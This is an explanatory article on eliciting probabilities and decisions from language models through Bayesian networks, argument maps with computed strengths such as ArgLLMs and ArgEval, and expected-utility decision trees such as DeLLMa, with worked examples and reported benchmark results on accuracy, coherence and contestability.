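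Accuracy also varied by field. In medicine, most models beat uniform guesses even without descriptions of the variables. In engineering, the field with the most networks, OpenAI's models did well and the others did worse than uniform guesses. Most models did poorly in the social and environmental sciences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose outcomes were nearly certain and worst on those with uncertain outcomes, which suggests overconfidence, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Nafar and colleagues recommend vetting a model for its field as one would vet a human expert, and they warn that beating uniform guesses doesn't make a model's probabilities fit for safety-critical use.

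The probabilities in the "true" tables were counted from data for some networks in the collection, but for others they came from experts or were made up for a demonstration. For those others, a low divergence shows that a model agrees with the supplied numbers, not that its probabilities are accurate. The collection is also public, so some of the tables may have been in the models' training data.

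### Combining the model's numbers with data

An institution with some records of its own can use the model's number as a starting point and let the records correct it. A common method treats the model's opinion as a number of imaginary past cases, called pseudocounts:

p = (αq + c) / (α + n).

Here q is the model's probability, n is the number of real cases in that row of the table, c is how many of them had the outcome, and α is the number of real cases the model's estimate counts as. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of applicants with gaps in their records have paid enough contributions, but the benefits office finds that only 2 of 10 such applicants had. With α set to 10, the entry becomes (7 + 2) / 20 = 0.45. If the office later has 100 cases, 20 of them with enough contributions, the entry falls to about 0.25.

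If the office stores all four inputs, an auditor can see that the model supplied half the weight behind the 0.45, because α / (α + n) is 10 / 20. The auditor can also set α to zero and get 0.2, the answer from the data alone. Neither check is possible if the table contains only "0.45". The record doesn't explain why the model wrote 0.7, but it limits how much that matters.

In the tests by Nafar and colleagues, combining GPT-4o's numbers with just three sampled cases gave a lower divergence than using 30 cases alone. The model's numbers still helped with 1,000 or more cases, mainly because unusual combinations of parent values rarely appeared in the sample. When the researchers sampled every row separately, the gain at large sample sizes disappeared. In a row with no cases, the formula returns q whatever α is. The rows for unusual applicants are therefore the ones most likely to contain the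 model's unsupported guesses, and the office has the least experience to check those guesses against.

The choice of α also matters. Nafar and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the total number of cases for the divergence tests, so a single real case in a row outweighed the model. For classification tests, they usually set it to half the total number of cases. If each row gets that full weight, as the formula implies, at most one row of a table can contain enough cases to outweigh the model, however many records an institution has. The institution could therefore truthfully claim to have combined the model's numbers with thousands of records even though most of the table's entries came mainly from the model.

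The classification tests used nine datasets. With only ten training cases per dataset and a network structure found by a standard search program, probability tables based on data alone averaged an F1 of 0.63. Adding GPT-4o's probabilities raised the average to 0.70, almost the 0.71 achieved with all the training data. GPT-4o's probabilities alone scored 0.57. Across three models, the gain from adding the model's probabilities was statistically significant with 10 or 20 training cases but not with the full data.

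These averages include some failures. On a dataset about puffins, ten cases alone gave a score of 0.97, and adding GPT-4o's numbers lowered it to 0.91. On another dataset, tables written entirely by a model scored 0.93 with DeepSeek-V3, 0.24 with GPT-4o and 0.05 with GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3 supplied whole rows there, so the method may explain part of the difference. Without test data, a reviewer could not tell which of the three sets of tables to trust.

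Probabilities can also come from published research. *Verifiable Parameterization of Bayesian Networks from Scientific Literature*, by Gottal and Matthes, proposes rebuilding a Bayesian network's probability tables from statistical summaries, such as those in scientific papers, when the raw data are unavailable. An auditor could then trace an entry to a publication instead of to a language model's judgment.

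### Whether the numbers fit together

Even when a model's probabilities are accurate on average, they can contradict one another. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory, such as that the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to one and that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the conditional ones. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a system that always gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 would pass every test of coherence but convey nothing about the case.

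Li and colleagues tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of the 160 test items had exactly three possible labels, such as whether a set of medical abstracts supported "yes", "no" or "inconclusive" as the answer to a research question. They asked in separate queries whether a given label was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two labels was correct.

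The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated queries would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. The contradictions were largest where Jev was least certain, and those are the cases an overseer is most likely to review.

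Qwen's written probabilities were off by an average of 0.122. They were also very coarse, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of the answers. BIRD's seven-point verbal scale is similarly coarse by design. When the researchers used Qwen's next-word probabilities, the average error rose to 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. They ran Qwen without its reasoning mode, and stronger models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which OpenAI's GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities.

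Conditioning is harder, because a model has to change its probability by the right amount when it receives new evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-4o answered science questions with an average stated confidence of 0.93. When the researchers added a passage that belonged to a different question, its confidence dropped to 0.86, although irrelevant evidence should not have changed it. A helpful passage followed by contradictions of half its sentences raised its confidence from 0.93 to 0.98, almost the level it reached with the helpful passage alone.

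The best evidence on current models comes from Potash. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The probability that one of them, the Gazette, is a careful source is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model receives the records and gives each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. Potash then compares the model's direct answer with the answer calculated from the component probabilities it gave, and compares both with the truth. Potash asks some of the questions in three wordings to separate contradictions that persist from those that depend on the wording.

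The table gives the gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash estimated the persistent gap from the reworded subset, using a formula that gives large gaps extra weight, so the estimate can exceed the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap | Calculated answer closer to truth than direct answer |
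|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 44% |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap but need different remedies. GLM's answers mostly scatter around a coherent value, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's contradictions largely remain when the questions are reworded, and they differ from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't make any model more coherent.

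The last column shows that, for every model, the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth less than half the time. Splitting a judgment into entries, as scaffolds do, may make it easier to inspect, but in this test it usually didn't make the answer more accurate.

Potash's results also give some idea of how accurately current models turn words into numbers. The average error was around 0.1 when the records stated every probability. It rose to about 0.7 when they used words such as "usually", enough to turn a true 50% into 67%. Part of that error is just disagreement about what "usually" means, but the letters and reports in a real file contain many such words.

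### What a valid table hides

Each row of a Bayesian network's probability tables must sum to one, so designers rescale the model's answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that an applicant has paid enough contributions and, in a separate query, 0.6 that the applicant hasn't. Dividing each by the total of 1.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4. A model that answered 0.6 and 0.4 directly would produce the same row, so the row doesn't show that the original answers were inconsistent.

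The contradiction could change the decision. In the benefit example, the probabilities of the other two conditions multiply to 0.72. If wrongly refusing someone does twice as much harm as wrongly paying, the office should pay whenever the probability of eligibility is above one third. The model's first answer gives 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65, so the office pays. Its second answer implies a 0.4 chance of sufficient contributions, which gives 0.29, so the office refuses. The official sees only 0.6 in the table and a result of 0.43.

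Some designs avoid the contradiction by leaving out the second question. ANCHOR, for example, calculates the probability of the opposite outcome by subtracting the first answer from 1. This doesn't solve the problem, and neither does asking for all the options in a single multiple-choice question. Jev's answers to such questions always summed to 1, but they differed from its separate yes-or-no answers by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes-or-no answers didn't bring the two closer.

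Probabilities that sum to one are also only weak evidence that a model's estimates are consistent with each other. For every model Potash tested, the probabilities of the possible hidden states typically summed to within 0.02 of one. Rescaling them removed at most about a quarter of the average gap between the model's direct estimate of the overall probability and the one calculated from its other estimates. A finished network can't reveal the remaining contradictions, because it includes only the calculated probability.

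An auditor therefore needs the model's raw answers, their sum before rescaling and a direct answer to the final question. Comparing the direct answer with the calculated one can flag likely errors even when nobody knows the truth. For each model, Potash found that direct answers more than 0.5 away from the calculated one had two to five times the average error of those within 0.1. Some increase is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to prefer. When the two disagreed strongly, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, but the calculated answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

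### Which entries to check

The effect of a wrong entry depends on where it is in the network. Suppose 1 in 100 dismissal letters is forged, and a checking program flags 90% of forged letters and 5% of genuine ones. The probability that a flagged letter is forged is then

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.15.

If the program really flags only 1% of genuine letters, the probability is 0.48, so an error of four percentage points in that entry changes the answer by a factor of three. The same error in the 90% entry would only change the answer from 0.15 to 0.148. A model that writes 0.05 whenever something is unlikely, as Qwen often did, could easily make the first error.

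Sensitivity analysis finds such entries systematically. Software changes one entry at a time, adjusts the rest of its row so the row still sums to one, and records how far the final probability moves. Three recalculations are normally enough to work out the whole curve for an entry x, because the final probability always has the form (ax + b) / (cx + d). A reviewer can then start with the entries that could change the decision. In the benefit example, if the model puts the probability of sufficient contributions at 0.9, the office would still pay as long as the correct figure is above 0.46. There's therefore little point in arguing over whether it is 0.85 or 0.95.

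The ranking has to be redone for each case, because new evidence changes which entries matter. In the benefit network, the probability of having no regular income is 0.8 for someone out of work and 0.05 for someone in work. Before the office has confirmed anything, lowering the 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the probability of eligibility from 0.65 to 0.49, while raising the 0.05 to 0.5 has no effect, since people in work don't qualify whatever their income. Once bank statements prove that the applicant has no regular income, the probability of eligibility is 0.894. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.6 then reduces it only to 0.892, while raising the 0.05 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.84. A reviewer who had checked only the entries that mattered before the bank statements arrived would therefore have missed the 0.05.

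Using this together with pseudocounts, the reviewer should first check the entries that strongly affect this applicant's result and rest mostly on the model's opinion. But changing one entry at a time can miss the combined effect of errors in the same direction. Jev overstated the probability of single labels by about 0.05 on average. If a model overstated all three conditions in the benefit example by 0.05, the correct result would be 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 0.54 instead of 0.65. Correcting only one condition would lower the result by at most about 0.04. The reviewer should therefore also shift all the model's entries together and check whether the decision changes.

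## Argument maps with computed strengths

An argument map needs only one score for each argument, instead of a table of probabilities for each variable. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system of this kind called ArgLLMs (argumentative large language models), which judges whether a claim is true or false. Several later projects build on it.

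### From arguments to a verdict

ArgLLMs reach a verdict in four steps:

1. Write the arguments. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or "N/A" if it finds no convincing one. At depth two, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these, which makes six in all.
2. Score the arguments. For each one, the model gives its confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. This is the argument's base score.
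3. Score the claim. The designer either fixes the claim's base score at a neutral 0.5 or has the model estimate how likely the claim is to be true.
4. Calculate. Ordinary software computes the strength of each argument, starting with the outermost ones, and then the strength of the claim. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "false".

The formula in the last step is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which dates from 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters, s₁ to sₘ, into one number and those of all the attackers, a₁ to aₙ, into another:

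S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₘ)

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₙ)

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The formula then moves the base score b toward 1 if the support is stronger, or toward 0 if the attack is stronger:

strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if S ≥ A

strength = b − b × (A − S) if A > S

One of the published examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scored the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, at 0.85. It scored the attacking argument at 0.70, although that argument begins with the caveat that precise historical records are lacking. With a neutral base score, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the verdict is "true". If a reviewer raises the attacking argument's score to 0.90, the strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the verdict becomes "false".

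The paper's figure, however, gives this claim a strength of 0.75. The formula produces that value from these two arguments only if the claim's base score was about 0.71, which the figure doesn't show. With that base score, the reviewer couldn't reverse the verdict by changing only the attacking argument's score. Raising that score to 0.90 lowers the claim's strength to 0.67, and raising it to the maximum of 1.00 lowers the claim's strength to 0.60.

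At depth two, the formula runs twice. Suppose the attacker has a base score of 0.90, an argument against it has a score of 0.6, and an argument for it has a score of 0.2. The attacker's strength is then 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the supporter stays at 0.85, a claim with a neutral base score rises to about 0.66.

DF-QuAD can count the same reason twice, as BIRD's formula does. In the version where the supporter has 0.85 and the attacker has 0.90, the verdict is "false". If someone adds a second supporter that rewords the first, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.98. The claim's strength rises to 0.54, and the verdict becomes "true". ArgLLMs avoid this by allowing only one argument on each side, but this also excludes a second reason that is different from the first. Later systems allow any number of arguments, so their reviewers need to look for duplicates.

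The scores are also hard to interpret because the scoring prompt has the model consider both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A true but irrelevant argument and a relevant but false one could both get 0.4, and a reviewer couldn't tell which fault had lowered the score.

### How much rests on the claim's own score

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. The seven main models were small or inexpensive ones from 2023 and 2024, including Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o, a larger model, was tested only on MedClaim. The first three columns of numbers show the average accuracy of the seven main models.

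| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true-or-false answer | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| ArgLLM, neutral base score, depth 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ArgLLM, neutral base score, depth 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
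| ArgLLM, estimated base score, depth 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| ArgLLM, estimated base score, depth 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought while also explaining their verdicts faithfully. The performance claim holds only when the model also estimates the claim's base score. With a neutral base score, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and at depth one this lowered accuracy in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical claims fell from 0.83 to 0.74. The seven main models averaged 0.55 on those claims, where guessing would score 0.50.

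The estimated base score is essentially the model's direct answer. Its prompt is almost identical to the one for the "stated confidence" method, which uses no arguments. At depth one, the accuracy of ArgLLMs with an estimated base score never differed from that method's by more than 0.04. The arguments may still have reversed some verdicts, correcting some and making others wrong, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

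The formula makes such reversals difficult when the model is confident. If the model gives the claim 0.6, the attack has to exceed the support by 0.17 to make the verdict "false". At 0.8 the gap has to exceed 0.38, and at 0.9 it has to exceed 0.44. A reviewer can read both arguments, but no argument explains why the model gave the claim the score it did, and that score matters most.

The neutral version may also do worse because ties count as "false", regardless of the quality of the arguments. If the model gives both arguments the same score, which is likely when it tends to give round numbers, the claim stays at exactly 0.5. An estimated base score breaks such ties.

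Direct answers were also more accurate in a more recent test. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six collections of debates and discussions, including Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The model had to predict outcomes such as which side won. ArgLLMs were right 65.7% of the time at depth one and 64.6% at depth two, compared with 74.4% when the model answered directly.

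Han and colleagues' own method reached 78.4% accuracy. It has the model argue from the perspective of each participant in the debate, and it scores an argument's validity separately from its relevance, so a reviewer can dispute one without the other. The base score of the predicted outcome comes from a separate system, Perplexity Decider, which returns probabilities for given answers. That system alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the argument map added only 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the base score with 0.5.

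### Better scores for the arguments

Another option is to keep the claim's starting score at 0.5 and improve the scores of the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained a scoring model by running its scores through DF-QuAD and penalizing it when the claim's final strength was far from the correct answer. Their system allows any number of arguments on each side and answers "uncertain" if the final strength is between one third and two thirds.

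On 750 claims divided equally among "true", "false" and "uncertain", the system was right 67.7% of the time with the best trained scorer. Qwen's direct answers were right 63.5% of the time, or 65.9% after training on correct answers. When Qwen scored the arguments without special training, the system was right 58.5% of the time. It did almost as well (55.5%) when every argument got a score of 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side mattered. On a second set of real-world claims, Qwen's scores did practically no better than constant ones (40.6% against 40.5%, averaged over the three answers). The best trained scorer reached 47.1% there, and a model trained to answer directly reached 48.5%.

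A reviewer can't assume that the trained scores measure the strength of an argument, because the training rewards any score that leads to the right verdict. The researchers checked this with sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. Qwen's untrained scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, compared with 0.71 for the scorer that did best on the 750 claims. Further training on rankings and paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. The scorer sees the claim along with the argument, so it could learn to give high scores to any argument that supports a claim it considers true. The verdict would then leak into the number labelled as the argument's strength.

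A rubric makes the scores easier to trace. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026), which analyzes disaster policy, also fixes the main claim at 0.5 and calculates each argument's base score as the average of five ratings. One rating is 1.0 if the model finds no contradictions, 0.7 if it finds one and 0.3 if it finds two or more. Another is 1.0 if the argument's strongest modal verb is a strong one such as "must", 0.5 if it is a weak one such as "may" and 0.3 if there is none. An auditor can check where these numbers came from and see that emphatic wording raises an argument's base score.

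### What an edit is guaranteed to do

The main advantage of computing the verdict is that edits have predictable effects. In the 2024 paper, Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has two contestability properties. Both depend on whether an argument is for or against the claim overall, which is determined by the number of attacks on the path from the argument to the claim. If that number is even, the argument is for the claim, so an attack on an attacker helps the claim.

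- Base score contestability means that raising the base score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of an argument against it never raises the strength.
- Argument relation contestability means that adding an argument for the claim never lowers its strength, and adding one against it never raises it.

In the paper's example, ArgLLMs wrongly classified a claim from StrategyClaim as false. A user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true".

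An edit that "never lowers" a strength can still leave it unchanged. In DF-QuAD, if one supporter has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 regardless of the other supporters, so reducing a second supporter from 0.6 to 0.1 has no effect. Another formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of both properties, so such edits do change the strength except at the extremes of the scale. It subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters and applies a curve to the difference. In the Kepler example with a neutral base score, it gives 0.511, compared with 0.575 for DF-QuAD. The two formulas were about equally accurate in the tests.

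The computed strength therefore depends on the formula as well as the arguments, and neither 0.511 nor 0.575 is the probability that the claim is true. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes its strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Its formula gives an argument without supporters or attackers a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, with 0.50 corresponding to a base score of 0.

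Both proofs also assume that the map is a tree, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim. Real evidence doesn't always fit this structure. In the benefit example, a contribution record showing recent payments would support the argument that the applicant has paid for long enough, but it would also suggest that the applicant still has a job. Raising the record's score could then raise or lower the result.

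Combined edits can be even harder to predict. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the quadratic energy model in which two arguments each weaken a claim but together strengthen it. A reviewer who tested them one at a time would expect the claim to get stronger without them, but removing both would weaken it. This can't happen in a tree-shaped map, so a designer who wants predictable edits has a good reason to require one.

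Neither property guarantees that the arguments are true or that the map is complete. The map responds as predictably when a reviewer raises the score of a false argument as when a reviewer corrects a mistake. At depth one, ArgLLMs consider one reason on each side, so a decisive third reason would be missing unless a reviewer thought to add it.

The arguments may not be the model's own reasons, because the model writes one for each side as the prompt instructs. The explanations that Freedman and colleagues call faithful therefore accurately describe the calculation, but not necessarily the model's reasons.

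### One set of arguments for every case

A correction in ArgLLMs affects only one claim. If the model makes the same mistake about the next applicant, an official has to notice and correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which prepares general arguments from policy documents and reuses them in every case.

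The model first reads the documents and lists the options. It then writes arguments for and against each option, gives each argument a base score and a condition for when it applies, and translates the conditions into a form that software can check. For example, one argument against brain surgery applies only if the tumor involves a critical brain region or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of daily functioning.

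When a case arrives, the model only extracts facts from the description, such as the patient's age and the tumor's location. Ordinary software removes the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet and runs DF-QuAD on the rest to get a score for each option. Two patients with the same extracted facts always get the same recommendations.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The model listed 179 treatments from four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine common ones. They created 360 short patient descriptions, one for every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of daily functioning, three tumor locations and two sexes. They then used rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed to label each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended",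 which produced 3,240 labels.

ArgEval's results varied widely with its settings. With Qwen3-30B, the best version matched 88.2% of the labels, while the model alone matched 86.3% when it read the guidelines and scored each treatment directly. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, versions of ArgEval ranged from 44.3% to 84.9%, and direct scoring matched 87.8%. A flaw in the general arguments affects every patient, which probably explains the wide range. ArgEval also used much less computation. Even the version that used the most generated less than half as much text as direct scoring, because ArgEval doesn't need the model to reason about each patient.

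ArgEval's match rate fell in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 32 percentage points, when the model estimated each treatment's base score. The opposite happened with ArgLLMs. ArgEval sets the base score before it has any information about the patient, so a generally good treatment gets a high base score even when it is wrong for that patient. But Dejl and colleagues also adapted ArgLLMs to the task, with access to the patient description and the guidelines, and estimating the base score still lowered the match rate by about two points. With a neutral base score, this version stayed within three points of direct scoring. A neutral base score may therefore lower the match rate only slightly when the arguments come from good documents instead of the model's memory.

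The scoring rule may also favor neutral base scores. A "recommended" label matches scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If these ranges include their end points, a score of 0.5 matches any label. A treatment with a neutral base score gets 0.5 whenever none of its arguments apply.

To show the effect of a correction, the researchers took a version of ArgEval that matched 80.1% of the labels and examined its output for one patient. It ranked a full course of radiotherapy too high because four supporting arguments outweighed two correct attacking arguments that elderly patients usually do better with a shorter course. The researchers raised the attackers' scores slightly and lowered the supporters' scores until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. The system had also recommended surgery because it failed to account for the tumor's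 location in the thalamus, deep in the brain, which ruled surgery out. The researchers fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two of the facts the system was meant to extract.

After these changes, the system matched 87.8% of the labels across all 360 patients, about 250 more labels than before. It then beat gpt-oss-20b's direct scoring by about three labels out of 3,240. The correction improved so many labels partly because the researchers had built the test with each of the three tumor locations in 120 of the descriptions, so fixing one thalamus case fixes many others. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they chose their edits.

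A mistaken correction would spread just as far. An official who lowers an argument's score to get the right result for one applicant also lowers it for everyone else who meets the argument's condition. Before adopting a change, an institution should rerun old cases and examine every decision that changes. This takes little computation with ArgEval, because the software can recalculate every result from the new scores without using the language model again.

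### How large a correction has to be

A reviewer who knows the direction of an edit still needs to know how much to change. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for the smallest set of changes that produces a desired ranking of claims or options. They measure its size by adding up the changes to all the base scores.

By this measure, the smallest correction is often to the claim's own base score, which is the number with the least explanation. In the Kepler example with a neutral base score, a reviewer who wants the verdict "false" can raise the attacker's score or lower the supporter's by 0.15, or lower the claim's base score by only 0.09. With the base score of 0.71, the reviewer would have to change the two arguments' scores by a total of 0.44, or the claim's base score by 0.29. A program that always proposed the smallest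 correction would therefore suggest overwriting the model's answer and leaving the arguments unchanged.

Kampik and colleagues' method lets a designer prevent this by specifying which scores may change, but then there may be no solution. For example, if two options have the same supporters and attackers, no change to those arguments can reverse the options' order.

The researchers tested a search program on randomly generated maps with four or five layers of arguments, in which every argument supported or attacked every argument in the next layer. The program changed arguments' scores to try to put the three or eight claims in the last layer in a particular order. When it could change any score, it succeeded in at least 99 of 100 maps of each kind, but that task always has a trivial solution, which is to set every other argument's score to zero and give the claims scores in the desired order.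 When it could change only the middle layers, it succeeded in 83% and 87% of the four- and five-layer maps with three claims, but only 33% and 24% of those with eight. When it could change only the first layer, where the basic evidence would be, it almost always failed. Some of these failures may be due to the search method rather than the maps, and real maps are usually smaller and less densely connected.

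A reviewer may also accept that an argument is true but consider it irrelevant. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving each link a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying the argument's strength by that weight. In the neutral Kepler example, reducing the supporting link's weight from 1 to 0.8 makes the verdict "false" without changing any argument's score.

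Yin and colleagues also show how to calculate the lowest and highest strengths a reviewer can reach by changing the weights, and prove that every value in between is reachable. Here the range is 0.15 to 0.925. A system could display this range before a reviewer starts, so that reviewers don't attempt impossible corrections. In tests on random maps with 10 to 100 arguments, their program always found weights that produced the requested strength, usually in a fraction of a second. The requested strength was always the midpoint of the range, so a solution was certain to exist.

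Several corrections can produce the same result. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) makes a similar point about rankings, where more than one minimal set of changes can explain why a ranking has changed. In the Kepler example, a reviewer can get the verdict "false" by strengthening the attack, weakening the support, reducing the support's relevance or lowering the claim's own score. Each edit is a different statement about the evidence, and in a system such as ArgEval each would affect different future cases. The reviewer therefore has to decide which entry is wrong, and can't tell from the size of the correction.

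## Decision trees, expected utility and the model's own choices

An argument map can show that the case for a claim is stronger than the case against it, but not how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A decision tree accounts for that harm by assigning a value to every possible outcome, so the answer depends on how good or bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is.

### From a probability to a decision

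Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient now or wait. Treating scores 90 if the patient is ill and 70 if the patient is well, because healthy people get the side effects too. Waiting scores 20 if the patient is ill and 100 if the patient is well. Decision theorists call such scores utilities. To find the expected utility of each choice, software multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. If p is the probability of illness, then

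treating = 90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p

waiting = 20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

Treating and waiting have equal expected utility when p, the probability of illness, is 0.30. Treating is better above that threshold and waiting is better below it. If a language model's estimate of p is 25%, waiting has the higher expected utility, 80 compared with 75, but raising the estimate to 35% makes treating better, at 77 compared with 72.

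A model could easily answer both 25% and 35% for the same patient. The gap between them is about 0.48 in log-odds, and rewording the question caused more variation than that in four of the seven models Potash tested. *PlanU* (2025), which presents a planning method for language models, distinguishes uncertainty in the environment, such as a coin toss, from uncertainty that arises because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The branches of a decision tree represent only the first kind, so a reviewer who sees "35%" can't tell that the next run might have produced "25%".

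An error that reverses the decision can be minor. The two expected utilities differ by 100 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If the true probability is 25% and the model writes 35%, the wrong choice lowers expected utility by 5 points. If the true probability is 5%, the same entry lowers it by 25 points.

The threshold can also be calculated directly from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the formula:

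threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

Treating a healthy patient loses 30 points compared with waiting, and failing to treat an ill one loses 70, so the threshold is 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.30. A reviewer therefore has to agree only with these two differences, not all four scores.

Changing the values can reverse a decision, just as changing the probabilities can. If waiting scored 40 for an ill patient instead of 20, missing the illness would lower the score by 50 points, the threshold would rise to 37.5%, and a patient at 35% would wait. A hospital can compare its probabilities with past cases, but those cases can't show how bad a missed illness is compared with needless side effects. This is a good reason for people to set the values, even if a model supplies the probabilities.

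Longer trees can include choices about gathering information. At a 30% probability of illness, both options are worth 76 points. With a perfect test, the doctor would treat only ill patients, and the expected utility would be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 100 = 97. The test is therefore worth up to 21 points. At a 5% probability of illness, it would be worth at most 3.5 points.

### DeLLMa, an early system

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had a language model supply both the probabilities and the values. One of their test problems was a farmer's choice of which fruit to plant. The system goes through four steps:

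1. List the unknowns. The model names factors that could affect the farmer's revenue, with a few possible values for each.
2. Forecast them. It rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the ratings to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. Elicit preferences. Software draws random combinations of factor values and pairs each one with every fruit. The model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and a statistical formula converts the rankings into utilities.
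4. Calculate. Software averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the fruit with the highest average.

The formula in the third step is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rate players from the results of their games. It chooses utilities u so that the probability of outcome i ranking above outcome j is

e^uᵢ / (e^uᵢ + e^uⱼ)

This avoids asking the model for utilities directly, but rankings contain less information than an expected-utility calculation needs. A ranking can put a ruinous harvest last without showing how much worse it is than the one above it, a difference the farmer would care about.

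The fruit test used a US government report from September 2021 and the prices and yields of the following year. Liu and colleagues made 120 problems, one for each possible set of two or more of seven fruits. In the stock test, the model received 24 months of prices for seven stocks and chose one to hold during December 2023. With GPT-4, the best version of DeLLMa picked the most profitable fruit in 73.3% of problems and the most profitable stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when it answered directly. Random guessing would score about 30% on the fruit problems.

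The 120 fruit problems provide much less evidence than 120 independent problems would, because they all depend on the ranking of the same seven fruits in a single year. The best fruit is an option in 63 of them, and the second best is the right answer in another 31. A system given only the names of the best and second-best fruits would therefore score at least 78%. The version of GPT-4 also dates from November 2023, so its training data may have included results from the 2022 harvest.

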